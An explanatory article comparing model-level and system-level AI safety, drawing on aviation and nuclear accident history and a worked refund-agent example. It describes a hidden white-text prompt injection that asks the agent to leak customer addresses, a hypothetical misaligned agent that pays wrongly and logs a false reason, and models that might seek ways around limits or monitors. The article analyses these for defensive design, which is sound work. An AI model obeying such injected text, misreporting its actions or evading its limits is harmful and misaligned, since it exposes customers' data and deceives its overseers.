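# Model-level and system-level approaches to preventing harm from AI

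## The layers of a deployed AI system

Model-level and system-level safety are two approaches to preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI). A model is a trained network made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind sets by training. The public usually encounters a model as part of an AI system, which also includes written instructions, software, tools, permissions, monitoring and the people who run the service. At the model level, the developer can change the model itself, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests. At the system level, the developer and the deployer (the company that builds the model into a product and runs it) can add safeguards without changing the weights, such as filters, spending limits or a member of staff who approves large decisions.

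Large developers typically use both model-level and system-level approaches, so the disagreement is mostly about which to rely on more. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries treat safety as a property of the whole system, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same. Others answer that a sufficiently capable model could defeat any safeguards around it, in which case the model's own properties matter most.

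Agents have made the disagreement more practical, because a chatbot's mistake produces a bad answer, while an agent may already have acted on its mistake, for example by sending money. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own steps and tool use. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person.

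### A refund agent, layer by layer

Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service agent that reads incoming email, looks up orders and issues refunds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) discusses nearly the same case, starting with a human support worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker or make threats. The employer expects some of them to succeed, so it limits how much the worker can pay out.

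In this invented example, a retailer's customer service agent runs on a model rented from a developer over the internet. The agent can refund up to $50 on its own, and staff must approve anything larger. A customer emails to say that the refund for a $45 kettle never arrived and asks for it again. The email ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the agent to attach the addresses of the last ten customers to its reply. This is a prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes as untrusted text that enters an AI system and attempts to override its instructions.

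| Layer | What it does | Information available to it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Shapes what the model can learn; the developer can filter out dangerous material | Documents gathered before the product existed | Developer |
| Safety training | Gives the model lasting habits, such as refusing harmful requests or asking when a case is unclear | In training, the developer's examples; in use, only the text the model receives | Developer |
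| System instructions | Put the refund policy into words for the model | Nothing about this email, since the text predates it | Mainly the deployer |
| Input and output classifiers | Score emails and draft replies, and block suspicious ones | The message or reply, sometimes the conversation so far | Developer, deployer or both |
| Harness and permissions | Carry out the model's proposed actions within fixed limits | The action requested: order, amount, payee | Deployer, or the supplier of the software |
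| Human approval | Accepts or rejects refunds above $50 | The agent's summary, and the order record if the employee opens it | Deployer |
| Account monitoring | Finds patterns across many conversations and suspends accounts | Refund histories and logins, over weeks | Deployer for its customers, developer for its deployers |
| The deployer's organisation | Sets the policy and the limits, staffs the desk, can switch the agent off | Complaints, losses, audit logs | The deployer's management |
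| Outside defences | Hold, refuse or investigate suspicious payments | Payments across many shops, but not the emails | Banks, police, regulators |

Filtering the training data does almost nothing in the kettle case, because cheating a shop takes no rare knowledge. A model trained on data with no examples of lying would also be bad at telling whether customers are lying. Filtering suits rare and dangerous knowledge, but even there it has limits. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that much of this material has both good and bad uses. For example, the biology that helps a model assist with vaccines could also help someone modify a pathogen.

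Safety training does more. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injection patterns. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT try to make the assistant pass private information from a conversation to a third party, and that they usually fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. This is encouraging for the white text case, though OpenAI gives no rate and can only count the attacks it has noticed. It has little bearing on the kettle case, because whether the first refund arrived is recorded in the payments database and the model can't learn it through training.

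The retailer might use system instructions to tell the model to check that database before paying. But the model receives both those instructions and the customer's email as text. Developers train models to give the deployer's text priority over a user's, so this layer is only about as reliable as that training.

A classifier, usually a smaller model that judges text and can block it, might well catch the white line. The story about the missing refund is harder to catch. OpenAI observes that fully developed attacks usually get past filters on incoming text, because detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example is a 2025 email that read like a routine follow-up about a staff restructuring. In testing with one specific user request, the attack worked half the time.

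The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory, network access and permissions. Usage of the term varies a little. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes all the software and configuration through which a model receives context and produces effects outside itself, while Anthropic uses the word for the instructions and guardrails and lists tools separately. Limits set in the harness apply whether or not the email has fooled the model. If the harness opens only the records of the customer who wrote in, the model cannot attach the ten addresses. ChatGPT has a comparable check, which detects when the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party and then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. The $50 limit, however, does not assess who deserves a refund, so it lets the $45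 refund through.

Human approval also fails here, because nobody reviews refunds under $50. The retailer could lower the threshold to $10, but people would then have more refunds to review. Anthropic found that when a task needs dozens of approvals, users sometimes stop paying attention to the requests. Its coding product now offers a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start. This takes less of the user's attention, but the user checks the overall strategy instead of each step.

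If one person opens several accounts and claims refunds for forty kettles, account monitoring is the layer most likely to detect it, because each email taken alone would look innocent. Any fixed limit on refunds invites this behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a similar problem in banking. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their transfers over several days or accounts, and legislators then made the splitting itself an offence.

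The last two layers act slowly but have wide powers. Management can change the policy, and a Frontier Model Forum brief on securing agents lists measures deployers can already borrow from ordinary computer security: isolated environments for running the agent, the fewest permissions the task requires, monitoring for odd behaviour, and logs for later investigation. The bank's fraud team can compare payments across thousands of shops, but it doesn't know about the kettle.

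### Where the model ends and the system begins

Shah and colleagues divide safeguards into model-level and system-level measures. Against people who want to do harm with a model, the model-level measures are training it to refuse and suppressing dangerous capabilities, and the system-level measures are monitoring and giving access only to vetted users. They use the same division for harm that comes from the model itself. At the model level, developers improve oversight during training and train on a wider range of situations, so that the model pursues the goals they intended. At the system level, they assume that this has failed and treat the model much as a security department treats an employee who may be disloyal, with limited access, logging and monitoring. Shah and colleagues want both levels, as defence in depth, so that harm follows only if every safeguard fails.

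The Frontier Model Forum sorts the same measures more finely, into five groups:

- Capability limitation keeps knowledge or abilities out of the model, chiefly by filtering data; "unlearning" after training remains experimental.
- Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse improper requests and to keep to appropriate goals when it works alone.
- Detection and intervention covers classifiers, other automated checks and human review, with responses that run from blocking a reply to calling the police.
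- Access control governs who can use the model and what the model can touch. Permissions, isolated environments and human approval belong here.
- Supporting ecosystem measures help others defend themselves, for instance through shared threat information or better screening of DNA orders.

In Google DeepMind's sense, capability limitation and behavioural alignment are model-level, and detection and access control are system-level. The ecosystem group lies outside the product. The Forum leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture because its report is about model-level and system-level measures. That is a reasonable limit for a technical report, but it means the five groups do not cover all of safety. They leave out one layer of the refund agent, the manager who sets the refund limit and answers the complaints.

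The two levels overlap. When Shah and colleagues discuss training a model to refuse, the simplest method they name is adding an instruction to the system prompt, which changes no weights. Conversely, a classifier is a system-level safeguard, but it is also a model with its own weights. The Forum notes that it can even be a second copy of the model it monitors, in which case a weakness left by safety training may appear in both.

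Probes mix the two levels even more closely. A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it depends on them so closely that developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model. A probe also needs access to these activations, so a retailer that rents its model over the internet can run its own classifier on the emails, but only the model's developer can provide a probe.

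Human approval can also be built into either the harness or the model. The rule that an employee checks refunds above $50 is part of the harness. Anthropic also trains its models to pause and ask when a request is ambiguous, so in that case the decision to involve a person comes from the model's weights. Anthropic reports that its model Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more. It offers this as an indication of what the training achieves. However, the comparison is between kinds of task and doesn't include a model without that training, so the data show that the behaviour exists but don't show how much of it the training produced.

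Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, argue that what counts as "the system" depends on what someone is assessing. It may be a model alone, or an agent that already has its own harness and guardrails, and it can become a component in something larger. For example, the developer of the retailer's model may test the weights together with a set of classifiers and sell the bundle. The retailer then regards that bundle as "the model" and what it builds on top as the system. The bank regards the retailer and all its software as one merchant among thousands.

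Lu and Bengio also classify a supervisory model, which forecasts the consequences of a proposed action before the agent takes it, as a model-level component. Shah and colleagues put this sort of monitoring at the system level. The choice of label matters little as long as it is used consistently. The simplest test for a model-level measure is whether it changes the weights of the model that does the task, or what that model was trained on. By that test, the refund agent's system instructions, classifiers and probes are all system-level safeguards, even where another trained network does the judging.

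### Safety, reliability and alignment

Safety and reliability are different properties, though the words are often used as synonyms. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, defines a system as safe if it prevents accidents, meaning undesired or unplanned events that cause harm. No system prevents all accidents, so in practice engineers aim for an acceptably low risk. Reliability describes whether a component meets its specification and how often it fails to.

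The chapter borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to show that making something more reliable doesn't always make it safer. A tank holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make it more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve makes the tank safe even with thinner walls. Similarly, suppose a better model cuts the refund agent's wrongful refunds from one request in a hundred to one in a thousand, and the retailer responds by raising the refund limit from $50 to $5,000. If every wrongful refund runs up to the limit, the expected loss per request rises tenfold, from 50 cents to $5, even though the model makes a tenth as many errors.

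Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the ends its makers and users wanted. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to treating this as safety. She argues that, to an engineer, doing what the makers intended is a system requirement, and safety is a separate requirement that the system harm nobody, whether while meeting the system requirement or because of it. In her example, the system requirement for an automated car is that it moves into the correct lane for a turn. The safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could take the correct lane every time and still cause collisions. Similarly, an agent that carries out a retailer's policy of refusing refunds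 that customers are owed is aligned with the retailer but harms the customers.

Khlaaf's conclusion that alignment should not count even as a subset of safety goes too far for agents. Engineers define a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. If a model looks for ways around its own refund limit, its unwanted goals are a hazard in that sense. Khlaaf was writing in March 2023 about models such as GPT-3 and LaMDA, but her main point, that good intentions in the model do not replace an analysis of what the system can do to people, also applies to agents.

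A system can also be hazardous when the model has no fault and nobody is attacking it. An agent that reads email from strangers and can pay any bank account is hazardous even when no email arrives. OpenAI's security engineers call an outsider's way of influencing the agent a source, and an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context a sink. An attacker needs both. The retailer can hardly stop reading email, but it can remove most of the sink by restricting refunds to the card that paid for the order.

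### Misuse, accident and misalignment

The retailer can lose the same $45 in three different ways. If the customer received the first refund and lies to get a second, the harm is misuse, because a person intends it and uses the AI system to cause it. Shah and colleagues define misuse by the user's intention, which fits awkwardly when the culprit is a stranger whose email the agent reads. Misuse is still the natural word in that case, since a person intends the harm.

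Suppose instead that the customer is honest but mistaken. The refund did arrive, and she told the shop so by telephone, but nobody entered the call in the records, so the agent pays again. This is an accident, because nobody intended the harm and the model could not have foreseen it. Google DeepMind's paper calls such a case a mistake and gives a similar medical example, in which an AI system with access only to digital records misses what doctors told each other aloud. The textbook chapter's term "accident" would also cover other unplanned harms.

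In the third version the developer trained the model partly on customer satisfaction scores, and refunds raise those scores. The agent has the record of the first refund in front of it, pays a second time and writes a plausible reason in the log. That is misalignment: the model pursues an end, or uses a means, that neither its developer nor its user wanted. What separates it from an accident, for Shah and colleagues, is whether the reason for the harm lies inside the model and its training or out in the world. They count a reason as internal if the model could in principle predict it, even when it cannot put the reason into words and only a probe on its activations would reveal it. (Their fourth category, structural risk, covers harms from many people and systems interacting, where no single one is at fault.)

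The paper concludes from this that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, because misalignment comes from the model's training. Assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks requires looking at the whole setting. The paper limits its claim about misalignment to "specific inputs", and a model that behaves well on every email a tester tries may still misbehave on the next one. The claim also covers only whether the model is misaligned. How much money a misaligned refund agent can lose depends on its $50 limit, which is not part of the model.

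The remedies therefore differ. Better training might fix the agent that chases satisfaction scores, but it would not help with the missing telephone note. The spending limit caps the loss in all three versions but prevents it in none. Often one layer has the information to recognise a harm and another has the power to stop it. For example, the payments database has the correct record for the kettle, but it is the harness that can refuse the request. The retailer loses the $45, so it has good reason to watch for false claims. If the agent gives away ten home addresses, however, the loss falls first on ten customers who chose neither the model nor its permissions, and the retailer may be affected only through complaints or the law. For each harm, the evidence has to show which layers can recognise it, which can prevent it, and who has an incentive to do so.

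## What accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medicine taught engineers

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medicine have spent decades deciding how much to rely on each component and how much to rely on the safeguards around it. A component here can be a valve, a sensor, a program, a human operator or an AI model. Researchers who want AI developers to think about whole systems often cite accidents in these industries. The accidents support their case, but the same industries also set strict standards for individual components, and those standards get less attention.

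### How system safety began

System safety is the practice of looking for hazards in a whole system, including its operators and managers, before they cause an accident. It grew out of the American military's losses after the Second World War. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, reports that the Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 in accidents that killed 8,547 people. The usual explanation was pilot error, but many flight engineers argued that designers had to build safety into an aircraft, as they did performance and stability.

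The ballistic missiles of the 1950s strengthened their case, because the missiles blew up frequently and had no pilots to blame. On the first missile projects, nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system. Each designer, manager and engineer looked after their own part, and problems where the parts met went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos within 18 months of entering service. Leveson quotes an Air Force manual on another silo, whose designers chose the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface but did not consider that the crew would have to lower it, still fuelled, after an exercise. On the first attempt to do so, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, then the missile fell and exploded, widening the silo from 40 feet to about 100.

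Before system safety, engineers mostly relied on what they called fly-fix-fly. They flew the aircraft, found out why it crashed and fixed the cause. This helped to stop the same accident from happening twice, but the Department of Defense could not accept even a first accident with a nuclear weapon. The Air Force published the first system safety specification in 1962, and in 1969 a military standard made a system safety programme compulsory for everything the department bought. NASA adopted similar methods after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967.

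### Accidents in which no component fails

Leveson's central claim is that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators attributed the loss to brief false signals from the landing legs as they unfolded during the descent. Such signals were expected, but the software treated them as a sign of touchdown, as its specification required, and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as distinct from a component failure accident, in which something breaks. More reliable legs or software would not have saved the lander, because both worked as designed.

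The claim depends partly on the definition of failure. Leveson measures failure against the written specification, so she never counts a mistake in the specification as a component failure. Another engineer could reasonably call the lander's software faulty because it acted on a momentary signal. Under either definition, a programmer who tested the software against its specification would have passed it, and only someone who considered the legs and the software together could have found the problem.

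*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI case with the same structure. American health providers used a model to decide which high-risk patients should get extra care. The model used the cost of a patient's treatment to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had explicitly worried about bias, but testing how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed this problem.

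### The five levels of nuclear defence

The nuclear industry arranges its safeguards in five levels, and if one fails, the next comes into play. The standard description is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by the nuclear safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation |
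| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control more severe conditions and limit their consequences | Extra equipment and measures for managing the accident |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant |

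Levels 1 to 4 exist mostly to protect physical barriers, which in a water-cooled reactor are the fuel material, the cladding around it, the closed cooling circuit and the containment. According to Yllera's *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (2017), the advisory group first described the five levels in 1988, after the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA still uses them, for instance in *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

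The IAEA's advisers put prevention first among the five levels, because a plant generally performs worse once it has left normal conditions, which makes later measures less effective and less predictable. They also prohibit operators from using accident management at level 4 to excuse a poor design at an earlier level, and from running a plant with one element of the defence missing on the grounds that the others remain.

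Having several independent levels of protection between a fault and an accident also makes it easier to check how reliable each component is. Each component then needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can measure moderate failure rates from past experience. With fewer levels, a component must fail so rarely that there is very little data to check whether it is reliable enough. The advisers add that software reliability, safety culture and causes that disable several safeguards together are hard to measure this way, however many levels there are.

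### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulators decide how often they will tolerate a failure based on its consequences. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised its rules for large airliners in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) and explains how manufacturers can comply in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Its limits are average probabilities per flight hour, taken over the working life of every aircraft of a type.

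| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

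The last figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were writing standards for Concorde. They took the existing rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated roughly that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard together against that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally, which gave each one a limit of one per billion hours. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft built with it have been acceptably safe in service. It warns that a calculation alone does not prove compliance, especially if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

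A second rule, at least as important as the number, is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer thinks it is. The exceptions are narrow, such as a failure that physics makes wholly implausible. The FAA also counts several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. A manufacturer therefore cannot normally argue that one excellent component needs no backup.

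### Four accidents

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. The strong beam was dangerous if the target was not in its path. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had separate hardware interlocks that shut off the beam if the parts were in the wrong position. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to make the same checks. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, several of whom died. In some of these cases, the operator had corrected a typing mistake so quickly that the software registered only part of the change.

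Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993 and described how the same software error had blown fuses in the Therac-20 but harmed nobody. This is close to a controlled comparison, because both machines had the fault but the Therac-20's interlocks protected its patients. Correct software would also have prevented those overdoses, but the manufacturer did not know about the error. An interlock works even if nobody has found the error. Kroll and colleagues draw another lesson from the same investigation, that overconfidence in the design led people to discount the early incidents.

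The Boeing 737 MAX shows that software that works on one aircraft can be dangerous on another. Its software pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A military tanker, the KC-46, already used a version of this software, and Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing offered the tanker's record to regulators as sufficient evidence. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, while the airliner's acted on one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had not told pilots about the key differences.

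Indonesian investigators of the first 737 MAX crash found that Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS, its flight-control software, as only "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. A lower class requires less redundancy, so a mistaken assumption about people led to a weaker design. In 2020 Congress responded by telling the FAA to emphasise how manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to verify that crews will notice a warning and can act on it in time, though the agency still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error. AI developers can easily make Boeing's mistake by citing a model's good record as a chatbot as evidence that the same model can safely control payments.

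The hazard at Chernobyl was in the reactor's own physics. In most reactors the cooling water also helps to sustain the chain reaction, so the power falls if the water boils away. In the Soviet RBMK design, graphite sustained the reaction and the water mainly absorbed neutrons, so boiling raised the power, which boiled more water. The control rods made this worse because they had graphite sections at the lower end. When the rods entered the core from their highest position, the graphite displaced water and briefly raised the power at the bottom. On 26 April 1986, during a test at low power, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the rods into the core and helped to set off the surge that destroyed the reactor.

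The operators had also broken rules and switched off protective systems. The IAEA's advisory group at first placed most of the blame on them, but in 1992 it gave the reactor's design much more weight. Its 1996 report draws a broader lesson about inadequate defence in depth, weak regulation and safety culture. These criticisms are fair, but even with better procedures, operators would have had to guard every day against a reactor that tended towards runaway power increases when running at low power. Engineers repaired the remaining reactors of this type by changing the fuel, adding absorbers to the core and redesigning the rods. These repairs were largely equivalent to model-level changes in AI.

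Fukushima Daiichi had plenty of backups, but the location of its emergency generators mattered much more than their number. When the earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the plant's outside power, the reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami came over the sea wall and flooded the buildings that housed most of the generators and the electrical equipment they fed, along with batteries at some of the reactors. Three reactor cores melted. One air-cooled generator, in a building on higher ground, survived and kept two other reactors cool.

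In 1996, 15 years before the Fukushima accident, the IAEA's advisers warned that a flood could both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it. *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017) concludes that Fukushima confirmed the merits of defence in depth. All three writers are engineers at EDF, which runs France's reactors, so they have an interest in that conclusion. They are right that the plant's layers of protection were less independent than defence in depth requires. However, if engineers can always say after an accident that the plant applied the doctrine badly, accidents alone can never be evidence against it.

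### What these industries demand of components

Some AI researchers who cite this history use it mainly to argue against concentrating on the model. Kroll and colleagues, for example, criticise AI safety research for trying to make components more reliable instead of examining organisations and incentives. They accept that the model needs good properties, but say little about how much work aviation and nuclear power put into making their own components reliable.

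In a 2003 paper, Leveson describes civil aviation and nuclear power as reliability-oriented industries that concentrate on component failure, in contrast to the defence and space programmes where system safety developed. Aircraft manufacturers trace each hazard to particular components and set a reliability target for each one. Both industries also insist on "a high degree of single element integrity", which means that each part must be very good on its own. Strict requirements for individual components therefore account for part of the safety record of the two industries that AI researchers most often hold up as models of system thinking.

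Aircraft certification applies separate airworthiness standards to engines, propellers and the aircraft itself. Because nobody can test every possible state of a complex system, the FAA accepts evidence that the developer followed a sound process, which includes checking that the requirements were complete and correct and that the design met them. The worse the possible consequences, the more rigorous this process has to be. Developers of AI models cannot test every input either. But while an inspector can compare a conventional program's code with its requirements, no comparable document explains a trained model's weights.

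Some components have no effective barrier behind them. For example, it might not be feasible to provide independent levels of defence against the sudden rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. The IAEA's advisers accept this and ask for precautions in the vessel itself, such as careful choice of materials, extra safety margins and regular inspection. This is the strongest precedent in these industries for relying on a component's own properties. It applies when outside safeguards would not work. People who expect very capable models to defeat their safeguards think AI developers will face the same problem.

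Inherent safety removes the hazard by design. *System safety* (2018), an essay on Leveson's ideas, gives the example of storing radioactive solutions in containers that cannot come close enough together to start a chain reaction, so safety does not depend on an alarm or on an operator remembering a rule. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson rank eliminating hazards among the most effective ways to make a system safer, and redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive.

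Advocates of model-level and system-level approaches can both claim inherent safety. A developer that keeps dangerous biology out of the training data has tried to remove a hazard from the model. A retailer that gives its refund agent no way to pay a new bank account has removed a hazard from the harness without changing the model. The designer in the container example has to understand both the component and the system, because the right shape for one container depends on what happens when several stand side by side.

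### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed what became known as normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. As Dulac and colleagues summarise it, the theory rests on two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects many others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have accidents that nobody could foresee or prevent, and that extra safety devices make matters worse by adding complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that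 people should not build such systems where an accident would be extremely serious.

A rival group of researchers, including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Karl Weick, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had avoided disaster despite thousands of opportunities for it. They called these high-reliability organisations and attributed their record to clear agreement on safety as a goal, constant learning from near misses, duplication of people and equipment, and authority for junior staff to act in an emergency. On an aircraft carrier, for instance, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

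Dulac, Marais and Leveson think both schools are wrong, and their objection to the second is more damaging. Designers deliberately made air traffic control loosely coupled by dividing the airspace into sectors with limited contact between them, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The aircraft carriers were operating in peacetime when the researchers observed them, and could postpone flights in bad weather. La Porte and his co-author wrote that the people they studied knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing". By contrast, over 3,000 of the Space Shuttle's more than 4,000 most critical components had waivers that allowed flights to go ahead with potential problems unresolved.

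Local initiative can also do harm when decisions affect each other. Dulac and colleagues cite the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The people who designed the ship, planned its loading and set its timetable each made decisions without knowing how those decisions would combine. The example is imperfect because the crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep. But the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light, so one man's absence was enough for the ship to sail with them open.

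Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy. Designers can also simplify a system, replace a dangerous material or loosen the coupling between parts, and these changes often reduce complexity. This seems right, and it is practical advice for AI. For example, a retailer can loosen the coupling between an AI agent and the bank by holding every refund for an hour, which gives staff a chance to notice improper ones.

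Dulac and colleagues seem too dismissive of redundancy. They show convincingly that it can fail, as when mechanics left the O-rings off oil plugs in all three engines of an airliner and every engine lost oil pressure. But they do not compare accident rates with and without redundancy, and the FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic would be nearly impossible to meet without it. Leveson's 2003 paper lists redundancy among the measures behind civil aviation's success. Dulac and colleagues say it works best against random faults in simple, loosely coupled systems. An AI agent built on a poorly understood model looks more like the Shuttle than like air traffic control, so redundancy would probably protect it less well.

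### The limits of accident history

No country ran one set of reactors with excellent components and few barriers alongside another with the opposite arrangement, so nobody can say how much of the safety record in nuclear power or aviation is due to each. The two Therac machines come closest to such a comparison, but it covers only one fault. Accident research is also skewed toward failures, because investigators spend years on a crash and much less time, if any, on flights where a safeguard worked.

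Even thorough investigators have to choose what counts as a cause. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* points out that they can always trace a chain of events further back, and often stop at a cause that is familiar or politically convenient. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, American investigators blamed a crack caused by maintenance and left out a design error that let the wing's slats retract when the wing was damaged. The manufacturer did not have to change the design, and Leveson reports that later accidents involved the same flaw. Her criticism also applies to her own examples. An account of Chernobyl can start with the physics, the operators or the regulator, and each starting point leads to a different lesson.

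There is also a question of pace. Leveson attributes much of civil aviation's and nuclear power's success to designs that change slowly, which gives fly-fix-fly time to work. When airlines introduced computerised controls and displays, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began to make different kinds of errors. AI developers replace their models within months. Nuclear engineers could also assume that their barriers would fail independently, because the barriers relied on different physical principles, and Leveson notes that replacing physical devices with software undermines that assumption. The same worry applies to a classifier and a model trained in similar ways. (How much shared weaknesses reduce the protection from several safeguards is a matter of calculation.)

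Most importantly for AI, none of the components in these accidents was trying to get past its barriers. Boiling water follows known physics, and a faulty sensor has no goals. The FAA explicitly excludes sabotage and other intentional acts from the external events its safety analysis covers, so its one-in-a-billion figure was never meant to account for an adversary. The tsunami at Fukushima reached the generators because they were low down, and it could not have adapted if the operator had put them on a hill. A person misusing an AI system will look for weak points, and a capable misaligned model might do the same.

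## Arguments over whether safety can be a property of a model

A person can sometimes misuse a model without breaking its safety training, by leaving out what the request is for. In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety training therefore cannot be the main defence against misuse.

### Harm depends on context

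The argument has three steps:

1. Whether a model's output does harm depends on where and how someone uses it.
2. The model usually lacks this information, because a person with bad intentions can use it without supplying any.
3. The model therefore cannot reliably make the right decision, so the main defences against misuse have to be outside it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link or attachment that steals passwords or installs malicious software. In small tests, they found that models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person from public information. But the email itself is ordinary. It might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask her to open a file. The danger is in the file, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. A model that refused to write any such email would also have to refuse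 similar requests from marketing departments and project managers.

Similarly, even if a developer could train a model never to write anything false, a propagandist could still use it for disinformation by asking for accurate summaries of news stories and adding misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

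Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that defences belong mainly at the places where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which have improved over a couple of decades and work whether a person or a model wrote the email. They admit that this approach moves much of the burden to the rest of society. For instance, everyone now has to stop treating a realistic photograph as proof that something happened.

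The essay is mostly about misuse, including mild misuse such as cheating on homework. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument also applies to accidents, bias and prompt injection, "though less strongly", but they do not develop this in detail. They make an exception for sexual images of children, which they think a model should refuse to make because the images are harmful however they are used. They put the reproduction of memorised copyrighted material in the same category.

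Narayanan and Kapoor originally included sexual images of adults made without consent in their list of exceptions too, but removed them after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person in the image agreed. They still consider it reasonable for developers to refuse all nude images, because this burdens users much less than refusing all emails. This concession means that a model can prevent some misuse without information about the context, provided that refusing the whole category places little burden on users.

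### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose that requests for phishing emails and requests for marketing emails contain the same texts in the same proportions. A rule that looks only at the text refuses a given text with the same probability, whatever the sender's purpose. The share of each group it refuses is the average of that probability over the group's texts, so the two shares are equal, and a developer who uses such a rule to stop 90% of the phishing requests also stops 90% of the marketing requests.

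The overlap between harmful and harmless requests is rarely complete, because some criminals are careless. Suppose that 30% of harmful requests contain a giveaway that never appears in harmless ones, and the other 70% are indistinguishable from harmless requests. A rule based on the text alone can stop the careless 30% without refusing anyone else. But to stop 90% of harmful requests, it must also refuse about 86% of the requests that look harmless, and therefore the same share of honest requests.

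Even a good detector makes many mistakes when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. For a million requests, the results are:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | About 1,000 | About 998,900 | 999,900 |

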